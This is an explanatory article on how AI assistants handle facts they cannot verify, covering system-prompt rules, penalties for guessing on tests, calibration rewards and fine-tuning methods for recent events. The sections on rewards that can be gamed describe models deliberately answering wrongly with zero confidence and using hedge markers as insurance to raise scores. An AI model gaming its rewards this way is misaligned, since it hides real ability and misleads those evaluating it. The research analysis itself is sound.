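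A separate rule in the prompt says that Claude should flag any web address, figure, name or fact it can't verify when it states it, and that if it has no real basis for one, it should say it doesn't know "rather than guessing". This is close to the distinction between recalled claims and filler. If asked who signed an order, Claude may give a name it remembers, with a warning that it can't verify it, but it may not name whichever official seems most plausible.

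The rule is hard to apply literally because, without search, Claude can't verify any date it recalls, even that of a famous statute, and would have to attach a warning to nearly every sentence. The same prompt also calls for brief disclaimers. Claude therefore has to judge which details are doubtful, and this judgment can be wrong in the same way as its other estimates of its own confidence.

Anthropic's rules vary by model. The November 9 version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is more recent and also tells Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events, but it has no rule about unverified names and figures. It is much stricter about children's doses of over-the-counter medicines. When someone asks about one, Claude must find the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't find the label, it must not give a number from memory. Anthropic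 could write a similar rule for filing deadlines and section numbers, which also appear in official documents and can do harm when they are wrong.

The Opus 5 prompt also has a notice giving the dates of Fable 5's release, suspension and return. Willison says the notice is there to prevent wrong answers about the export controls. It states that the events came after the model's training data and that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". Claude should confirm the suspension if asked, link to Anthropic's statement, and look for newer information when it can search.

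With the notice in its context, Claude can make an attested claim about the suspension instead of denying it. The user can't see the notice, so Claude still has to name its source or give the link. The notice leaves out who signed the government's letter and which regulation the letter cited, so Claude could still guess at those details.

Anthropic had used a similar fix before. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president. Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny it. Opus 4.6's training data ran past the inauguration in January 2025, but presumably most of it was from before then. Anthropic dropped the statement for Opus 4.7, which has newer training data.

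Such notices can cover a few prominent events, but a company can't write one for every regulation. It may not even write one for events that involve the company itself. Fable 5.1's reliable cutoff is the end of June, after the suspension and just before Fable 5 returned on July 1, but its September prompt has no notice about either event.

The published prompts also appear to leave out some instructions on web search. When Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published text, it replied that its full instructions include further blocks, among them guidelines on web search and citations. If the model's own account is accurate, outsiders can read what Claude should say when it can't search, but not all of what it is told about when to search. The published Opus 4.7 prompt did tell Claude to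 use tools such as search to fill in missing information before asking the user for it.

### Principles behind the prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish longer documents about how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. It includes "calibrated" in a list of honesty qualities that Zvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Claude should acknowledge when it doesn't know something and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, which amounts to faithful calibration. The prompts' instruction to mention that information may be outdated is a useful addition because it also covers errors the model has no reason to suspect.

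OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Versions from 2025 ranked the possible outcomes of an uncertain question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. ChatGPT's reply about Maduro falls in the last category. However, the ranking doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before, so it can't settle whether a model that is 60% sure of a date should give it with a hedge or leave it out.

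On August 18, 2026, OpenAI updated the Spec to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). False and unsupported premises call for different replies. If a user gives the wrong year for a famous statute, the assistant can correct it. If a user mentions an order from last week, the assistant may have no evidence for or against the premise, so it should search or leave the question open.

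### Do the instructions work?

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target and doesn't claim that the company's models already meet it. The Maduro denial came months after the ranking that placed confident errors last.

The best evidence on instructions about search comes from Amani and colleagues. They took the search instructions of three OpenAI models, which other people had extracted and posted online, and gave each model the others' instructions. The table shows how many of the 1,000 messages led to a search:

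| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | With GPT-4.1-mini's | With o4-mini's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

Giving o4-mini GPT-5.3-chat's instructions cut its searches by a quarter, so the wording of instructions can matter. But with those same instructions, o4-mini still searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. Which model was used had a larger effect than any of the instructions. A more direct instruction, such as "always search before describing a regulation", might have a larger effect than these did.

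Telling models to admit ignorance also has uneven results. Every model in Pęzik and colleagues' news test had the same instruction not to speculate, but Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly all questions about the latest events and GPT-OSS-120B answered most of them. The researchers didn't run the test without the instruction, so the results don't show how much it helped either model.

Anthropic hasn't published a test of its rule to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after a model's training cutoff. Researchers could test it by asking a model about real and invented regulations, all dated after its cutoff, with and without the rule in its prompt. With search off, a model that follows the rule shouldn't confirm or deny that any of the regulations exist, since it has no evidence to tell the real ones from the invented ones. With search on, it should confirm the real ones and report that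 it found no record of the others.

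## Rewards that make guessing costly

A prompt that tells an assistant not to guess has to work against the assistant's training, because most tests of language models reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model asked who signed an export directive has some chance of a point if it names an official, and none if it says it doesn't know.

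Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never gives the best expected score under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. One of those answers must be right, so at least one has a chance above zero, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess because, as OpenAI points out, a guess still has the higher expected score when a search finds nothing useful.

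Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, so a test can shape an assistant's behavior even if nobody trains on it directly. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains invented details. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini beat GPT-5-mini slightly on accuracy but gave wrong answers more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

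### Setting the price of an error

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × L.

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence, t, we set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

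L = t/(1 − t).

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The table applies this penalty to three claims about the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models, using made-up confidence levels for a model that hasn't seen the directive.

| Claim | Confidence | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 |
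| The directive relied on the AI Diffusion Rule | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.60 |
| Howard Lutnick signed the directive | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.20 |

With no penalty, the model's best choice is to state all three claims, which earns an expected 1.75 points. It would lose an average of 2 points by doing so with the penalty, so it should state only the first. Lutnick did sign the directive, so the penalty also leads the model to omit a correct detail.

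A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. A filing deadline might warrant the higher threshold, since a wrong deadline can harm a reader far more than a wrong remark about an agency's history. OpenAI's 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

India's JEE entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT penalized wrong answers in a similar way, and students knew the rule before they started. Kalai and colleagues want tests for language models to state the rule in each question too, a practice they call an open rubric. A test can instead give partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, guessing again raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 75% confident.

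They tried this on SimpleQA with four models and a simple safeguard against guessing. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
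| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy in the first column, so a developer might reject it. With a penalty of 1, the safeguard raises every score whether or not the question includes the rule, so the penalty alone is enough to make it attractive. Including the rule lets a single model do well under different penalties. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to guess, so it had been holding back answers that were often right. The third column tests the safeguard less directly, because there the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

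With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the questions included the rule. They would have scored higher by declining every question. Stating a penalty helps only if a model can judge how likely it is to be right. Most users don't state one, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

### A reward for an accurate number

Reinforcement learning can train that judgment directly. The model gives an answer and a confidence, q, and its reward depends on both. The reward should use a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score to a model that states its true probability of being right. The Brier score, which squares the difference between confidence and outcome, is one such rule. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected squared error is

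p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when q equals p. Overstating and understating confidence by the same amount therefore carry the same penalty.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this with a reward for being right:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward works out to p² − (q − p)². A model should therefore choose the answer most likely to be right and state its real confidence in it. For the claim about the AI Diffusion Rule, which the model thinks is 60% likely, stating 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.36, and stating 1.0 has one of 0.20. For the claim about Lutnick, honesty has an expected reward of 0.04 and full confidence loses 0.60.

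This reward doesn't teach a model to leave the guess out, because an honest guess always has an expected reward above zero, while declining counts as wrong and earns at most zero. The model learns to give Lutnick's name with a low confidence score, so something else has to hedge or delete the claim.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on two paragraphs. Every question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the necessary ones for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest. They then tested the model on more of these questions and on six other datasets.

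| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty about every answer. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved less. Reporting a confidence of 0.62 for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the model trained with the Brier term.

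Changing the reward reduced calibration error more than prompting the model to analyze its uncertainty. The prompt lowered the error of the model rewarded only for correctness from 0.37 to just 0.34, while the model trained for calibration had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis. On unfamiliar datasets, the calibration-trained model's error was still 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Guo, Gu and colleagues trained for calibration with the same reward, written differently.

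### Rewards that models can game

The reward needs its correctness term because, with the Brier term alone, a model can earn a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained small models with a range of rewards to see when this happens.

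Doubling the weight of the Brier term is enough to create the problem. The expected reward for an honest answer becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 0.5, so on hard questions a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a higher reward. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier term, the threshold rises to about 0.65. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random.

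| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier term | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic term | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled term, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Some of its replies were "Unknown", with a confidence of zero.

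Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, because they want a model to make its best effort on every question. For a policy summary, declining below 50% confidence may be what the reader needs, and a penalty of 1 per error is meant to produce the same behavior. But these rewards score "Unknown" and a deliberately false name equally if both are given with zero confidence, even though the false name could mislead a reader who overlooks the confidence score.

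Tan and colleagues also worked out which rewards are safe from this problem in theory, and connected them to the threshold penalty. If an answer is graded at many thresholds at once, a model that states a confidence of 0.6 counts as answering at every threshold below 0.6 and abstaining at every threshold above it. A weighted average of the scores over all thresholds is a safe reward, and different weights give different safe rewards. Giving each threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t) produces the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

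Other weights penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly leaned in the expected direction. A developer could use such weights to make an assistant err toward caution about deadlines. However, the most cautious reward in the comparison, though safe in theory, cut the Qwen model's accuracy on the easier problems in a mathematics dataset from 53% to 33%.

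### Scoring every claim

All these rewards use one confidence score for the whole answer, but a policy summary needs a score for each claim. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) used a method called CURE to train models to do this. The model reasons about the question, then lists atomic claims with a confidence for each, such as 0.3 for a date it can't confirm. It then writes the final answer from the claims above a chosen cutoff and shows their scores.

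Training begins with examples in this format. A separate program checks each claim against search results, and another model rewrites the confidence scores to be above 0.8 for supported claims, around 0.5 for those with inconclusive evidence and near zero for unsupported ones. A first round of reinforcement learning then teaches the model to write claims that are relevant, possible to check and consistent with its own reasoning.

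The next stage trains calibration on pairs of outputs. Both outputs in a pair contain the same claims, but one has corrected confidence scores, and the model learns to prefer it. In the last stage, the model earns

reward = Σ (z − 0.6),

where z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If the output breaks the rules from the first round, it earns −1 instead. Only the wording of the claims receives this training signal, so the confidence scores stay as the previous stage left them.

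A true claim therefore gains 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6, so a claim is worth including only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. This is Kalai and colleagues' penalty for a threshold of 0.6, divided by 2.5 and applied to each claim. The model should include the claim about the bureau (0.95) and leave out the one about Lutnick (0.2), while the one about the Diffusion Rule (0.6) breaks even.

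With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, CURE raised the share of accurate claims from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact, a test of long factual answers, and from 45.7% to 65.9% in biographies. About a third of the claims in biographies were still wrong. The confidence scores for biographies did not improve, as calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.68. On FactBench, another set of open-ended questions, the full method reached an AUROC of 0.67.

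Liu and Wang also tried to train accuracy and calibration together, and about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. As the model improved, most of its claims were true, so high confidence was usually justified. Reinforcement learning also compares whole outputs that contain different claims, so differences in truth outweighed differences in calibration. Comparing pairs of outputs with identical claims avoids this problem. The experiment isn't a clean test of Damani and colleagues' reward, though, because the joint formula added a full point per claim before subtracting the Brier term, so a false claim with zero confidence would have earned 0.4.

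### Rewarding self-knowledge

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues train models for faithful calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches its internal confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback, gives extra weight to answers where the model correctly predicts how faithful its own scores are.

The model writes several answers to a question, with a confidence score for each sentence. Repeated sampling gives an estimate of its internal confidence in each one. F is the share of sentences whose stated score falls within a set margin of that estimate, and the model is asked to predict this share. If its prediction is P, the quality of its self-assessment is

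Z = 1 − (P − F)².

Reinforcement learning then strengthens or weakens each answer according to its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average for the group. Here the advantage is

A = (o − ō) + (f − f̄) × (1 + Z) if f is above f̄, and

A = (o − ō) + (f − f̄) otherwise,

where f is the reward for faithfulness, o is the combined reward for accuracy, factual calibration and format, and a bar marks the group average.

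Suppose an answer about a new rule has four sentences, and three are scored as faithful, so F is 0.75. If the model predicted 0.75, Z is 1 and the answer's lead in faithfulness counts double. If it predicted 0.25, Z is 0.75 and the lead counts 1.75 times. A model that always predicted 0.5 would have a Z of at least 0.75, so most of the extra weight doesn't depend on good self-assessment.

The training used 2,000 short factual questions from PopQA. The researchers tested the models on ten datasets, using a faithfulness score on which 1 is perfect.

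| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Prompt to reflect on uncertainty | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, after rewriting scores as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the Qwen model on PopQA but not on most of the other datasets, while the new method improved it on all of them. Both small models also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61), which had only the prompt.

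The last row adds the separate step in which a second model turns the scores into hedges. Keeping this step out of the training lets a developer change the style of the hedges without retraining the model. It also avoids reinforcement learning's tendency to settle on a few phrases. The table shows that turning the scores into hedges loses little faithfulness. But the second model gets only a score for each sentence, which is enough to choose between "probably" and "certainly" but not between "the notice states" and "I recall".

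### How training can go wrong

A model can satisfy a calibration reward on average by giving nearly every answer the same confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three open models were close to doing this before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of their stated confidence scores were below 0.5, and even their wrong answers mostly had high scores.

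Training one of them with Damani and colleagues' reward lowered its calibration error but didn't make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its confidence kept moving between a few high values. Its accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier set of math problems to a harder one, while its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

The cause lies in how reinforcement learning explores. A model learns only from the confidence values it happens to state, and the strength of the training signal for each value is

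πᵢ × (uᵢ − J),

where πᵢ is the probability of stating that value, uᵢ is its expected reward and J is the average reward. If a model says "0.2" once in a thousand answers, the push toward 0.2 is a thousand times weaker than the difference in reward would suggest, even when 0.2 is exactly right.

Wang and colleagues address this by first teaching the model to use a wider range of confidence values. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the share of answers that were right and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 10 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.1. They then choose training examples so that every target is equally common, and the model imitates the reasoning only from right answers. Adding this initial training improved all five calibration methods they tested. With Damani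 and colleagues' reward, the calibration error on unfamiliar kinds of questions fell from 0.31 to 0.18, and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71.

Penalties for errors can also make answers shorter and less informative. If CURE subtracted 1 point per claim instead of 0.6, even a claim certain to be true would earn nothing, so the model would have no reason to make any. Liu and Wang found that answers did omit more at a setting of 1. A model can also score well by making safe but useless claims. Four claims like "the agency published a notice" would earn 1.6 points in total, while a start date with a confidence of 0.55 would lose 0.05 on average. CURE's relevance check is meant to stop a model from padding its answers with true statements that don't address the question, but an uninformative claim can still be relevant.

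Hedges can become a kind of insurance. Guo, Gu and colleagues trained a model to mark its reasoning whenever it was unsure, with these rewards:

| Result | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0.0 |

The marker raises the score by 2 points if the answer is wrong and lowers it by 1.5 if the answer is right, so using it improves the expected score whenever confidence is below about 57%. Without the deduction on right answers, the model would score best by marking everything, and readers would learn nothing from the marks. The reward also penalizes using more than two markers in one response. After training, 59% of wrong answers had a marker, up from 38%, so many errors still came without a warning.

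### Truth without basis

These rewards depend on whether a claim is true, or on whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy or consistency, but not on where the claim came from. If a model writes that Howard Lutnick signed the June directive, it gets the same point under Kalai and colleagues' penalty whether it found his name in the letter, recalled it from a news report or guessed that the most senior official had signed.

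This happens in training on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues removed one or both necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of their questions but graded every answer against the same reference text. A model given neither paragraph can therefore earn full credit for correctness by recalling the answer or guessing it right. In Tan and colleagues' version, the model trained only for correctness still answered 21% of the hard questions correctly, and those questions presumably include the ones missing both necessary paragraphs. If an assistant is supposed to summarize the documents it is given, those answers should count as unsupported.

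CURE's verification has a similar gap. It checks claims against search results that the model didn't have while writing, so a guess about Lutnick would count as supported if a news site confirmed it. The method also checks that claims are consistent with the model's reasoning, but that reasoning can contain the same guess. In Wang and colleagues' training data, if the model gives the right name in 10 of 50 attempts, each correct answer gets a target of 0.6, although the model may have had no better reason for it than for the 40 wrong answers. Guo, Gu and colleagues' rewards go further by giving a lucky guess 1.5 more points if the model doesn't express uncertainty.

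Rewarding calibration only partly teaches a model to separate documented facts from guesses. Guesses are wrong more often, so over time the model should learn to give them lower confidence, which may be enough for a reader who cares only about whether a claim is true. But confidence separates the two only to the extent that how the model arrived at a claim predicts whether the claim is true. A model can be equally and correctly confident in a date it read, a date it recalls and a date it worked out by subtraction, and a reward for calibration doesn't train it to tell the reader which is which.

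Sometimes a source differs from the truth, as with the congressional letter that cites title 14 where it should cite title 15. If the grader checks only which title the government relied on, an assistant that accurately reports "the letter cites title 14" might lose points, while one that silently corrects the citation from memory would gain points despite misreporting the letter.

### What a reward for stated basis would need

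None of these methods trains a model to indicate where its claims come from. A reward for doing so would have to be based on separate scores for the claim and its stated source. Otherwise, a true claim could make up for a false attribution such as "the notice states".

The next table shows one possible scoring scheme. A true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 3. A wrong source marker loses another 3, and a claim marked as a guess earns 0 whether it is true or false. In the first four rows, the model doesn't have the letter in its context and is guessing.

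| What the model writes | Truth | Marker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The letter names Howard Lutnick as the signatory" | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| "I recall that Howard Lutnick signed it" | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| "I'm guessing that Howard Lutnick signed it" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing about the signatory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The letter names Howard Lutnick as the signatory", with the letter in context | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first and last rows contain the same true sentence, so the grader can tell them apart only if it has a record of what the model was given. Mason and Anand's proof about automated supervisors also implies that the grader needs this record.

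The record helps in grading attested and inferred claims, but it is empty for recalled claims and guesses, so those are much harder to grade. Repeated sampling could expose some of the guesses, and researchers could search the training data of open models.

A stronger check is to give a model the same notice with and without its start date and see whether the marker changes. The model should write "the notice states" when the date is included, and otherwise switch to "I recall", mark the date as a guess, or report that the notice gives no date. HotpotQA's missing paragraphs already allow this comparison, but the grading doesn't use it.

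The reward also has to count "not stated in the notice" as a good answer when it is true. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks the necessary information should say so with full confidence or guess with almost none. The choice is easier for a summary, because the model can check whether a notice names its signatory and be certain that it doesn't, even with no idea who signed it.

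CURE's results suggest training on pairs of summaries that make identical claims but mark them differently, so that graders compare only the markers. If the claims also differ, those differences may outweigh the differences between markers, as they did with confidence scores in CURE.

A model could also game such a reward by copying sentences from the notice, marking them all correctly, and avoiding every useful inference, such as how many days the public has to comment. Graders could counter this with a list of points that a good summary must cover, including some that the model has to infer from the notice.

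## Training examples built around the cutoff

Rewards can't teach an assistant to write "My training data ends in January 2026, so I can't tell whether that happened" if it never produces such a sentence. Developers can introduce such sentences through fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of examples. They have to choose the examples carefully, because fine-tuning a model on facts it hasn't learned can make it less accurate about facts it has learned and less likely to admit ignorance.

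### How new facts teach a model to guess

If a developer fine-tunes a model to answer "Who signed the June 12 directive?" with "Howard Lutnick", but the model has never encountered the directive, the example trains it to produce a name without any basis. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this concern in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Their models learned unfamiliar facts slowly, and their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned them. The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know".

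*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another 2024 finding that helps explain why this replacement might work. When a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the responses it learned to give to unfamiliar questions during training. If those responses confidently stated names, the model will confidently state a name too.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment with newer models. They asked each model many factual questions in several ways and kept only the questions it always or never got right. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,000 familiar and 8,000 unfamiliar facts, and tested it on familiar facts that weren't in the training set. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

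| Training | New facts learned | Other familiar facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts only | Not applicable | 96% |
| Familiar and new facts | 95% | 78% |
| The same, changing only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |
| The same, with self-distillation | About 93% or more | 91% |

Self-distillation adds a penalty when the model's predictions drift from those of an earlier copy of itself. With this penalty, the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it and forgot far fewer old ones.

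The forgetting seems to come mainly from interference between similar facts. Kaplan and colleagues taught models invented facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others about random codes. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. If a general habit of guessing were the main cause, training on the codes should have caused similar forgetting, since the model had no basis for those answers either.

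However, this experiment counts an error as a hallucination only if the model had answered the same question correctly before, so it doesn't measure whether the model starts answering questions it should decline.

### Keeping the ability to decline

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, measured that second kind of damage. They asked Llama 3 8B whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025, a date after the model's cutoff. The correct answer was Pope Francis. The original model replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement. Of the versions fine-tuned on an unrelated set of invented facts, one answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy" and another answered Ringo Starr.

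SEAT, the method they propose, changes fine-tuning in two ways. It freezes most of the model's parameters, 80% in the best setting, which limits how far its internal state can drift. It also makes a copy of each training example with the subject replaced by a fictitious one, and penalizes the model if its predictions on the copy differ from the original model's. The total loss is

loss = error on the new facts + γ × difference from the original model on the altered copies,

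where γ sets the strength of the penalty. A model that learns about one company's contract should therefore still decline a question about a company it has never heard of.

The next table gives the share of Llama 3 8B's responses to unanswerable questions that human judges rated as admissions of ignorance. Each column is for a different set of new facts.

| Method | Invented facts (PISTOL) | Invented facts (TOFU) | News from January to June 2025 |
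|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixing in other unfamiliar data | 81% | 49% | 65% |
| SEAT | 95% | 98% | 98% |

All three methods learned the new facts almost perfectly. With SEAT, the models still answered 99% of ordinary factual questions correctly, so they hadn't started to decline everything. Both changes were necessary. In the PISTOL experiment, freezing parameters alone gave 81% and the penalty alone gave 63%.

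SEAT preserves a habit the model already has, so it can't help a model that denies recent events before fine-tuning. Its altered copies may also not cover the hardest policy case, an unknown order from a well-known agency. To cover that case, a developer would probably need to replace the order but keep the agency's name.

### A fictional future

Teaching this habit requires events that are not in any model's training data. Real news works only until the next model is trained on it. Changing an established fact creates a different problem, because it contradicts other facts the model has learned. If a developer teaches a model that the United Kingdom is in Oceania, questions about European soccer stop making sense.

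Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, avoid both problems by using fictional future events. Their benchmark, PARALLELEVENTS, contains 41 events set between 2030 and 2035, including a typhoon, a British general election, a World Cup and the incorporation of new cities. The researchers took structured records of real events from Wikidata and had a language model write new ones in the same format. Human annotators then checked that, for example, a storm's wind speed matched its severity and no two disasters struck the same place at once. They rejected about 27% of the events and edited 35% of the entities in the rest. The work took about 350 hours.

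The SYNAPSE training method has two main stages. In the first, GPT-4.1 writes news articles about the events, and a smaller model trains on them by predicting the next token. In the second, the smaller model learns from preference pairs, each with a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

| Subject of the question | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| An event in the training articles | The right answer, usually with reasoning | An outdated or invented answer, a denial, or an unnecessary "I don't know" |
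| A tiny detail of such an event, such as the temperature that day | What the model knows, and that it lacks this detail | An invented detail |
| Another invented event, dated 2030–2035 | The model has no record of the event; it may add a vague hypothesis, labeled as one | A confident invented account |
| An invented event dated 2036 or later | The event postdates the model's cutoff of December 2035 | A confident invented account |

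The last two rows give different reasons for abstaining, which a single "I don't know" would merge. "No record" can be evidence that an event didn't happen, and it is stronger evidence when the training data covers such events well. Suppose half the rules that users ask about are real. If a model has learned 95% of the real ones, a rule it has no record of has about a 5% chance of being real. If it has learned only 20%, as it might for county ordinances, the chance is 44%. If an event is dated after the cutoff, the lack of a record isn't evidence that it didn't happen.

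### The preference loss

SYNAPSE trains on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that needs no separate grader. For a question x with a preferred answer w and a rejected answer r,

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w|x) ÷ π₀(w|x)) − log(π(r|x) ÷ π₀(r|x))]).

Here π(w|x) is the probability the model gives the preferred answer, and π₀(w|x) is the probability from a frozen reference copy. Each ratio measures how much more likely an answer has become. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β, which is 0.1 in SYNAPSE, sets how strongly the difference counts.

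When training starts, both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training multiplies the probability of "I have no record of this event" by 148 and divides the probability of the invented account by 148. The bracket is then about 10, which is scaled by 0.1 to give σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss falls to 0.31. In an answer of 50 tokens, a 148-fold increase takes a rise of only about 10% in the probability of each token.

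This loss can also fall when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops further. SYNAPSE adds a small term, −0.1 × log π(w|x), that rewards the preferred answer directly. Zheng and colleagues included it to keep the model from drifting too far from its original behavior.

### What SYNAPSE achieved

Zheng and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 14.23 percentage points over earlier methods across three small models. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B after the researchers taught it 542 facts. The label "Facts in the prompt" refers to IKE, the strongest earlier method, which places 32 retrieved facts in the model's context without changing the model itself.

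| Method | All questions | One fact | Several linked facts | Consequences of an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | 64% | 96% | 44% | 41% |
| SYNAPSE | 74% | 88% | 44% | 84% |
| SYNAPSE with 10 facts in the prompt | 80% | 99% | 55% | 77% |

Policy summaries depend mostly on single facts, and prompting with IKE handled those better than training with SYNAPSE. About 64% of the questions that IKE got right and SYNAPSE got wrong concerned exact numbers, such as a typhoon's wind speed. A policy's start date or threshold is the same kind of detail, so an assistant should still get it from a document.

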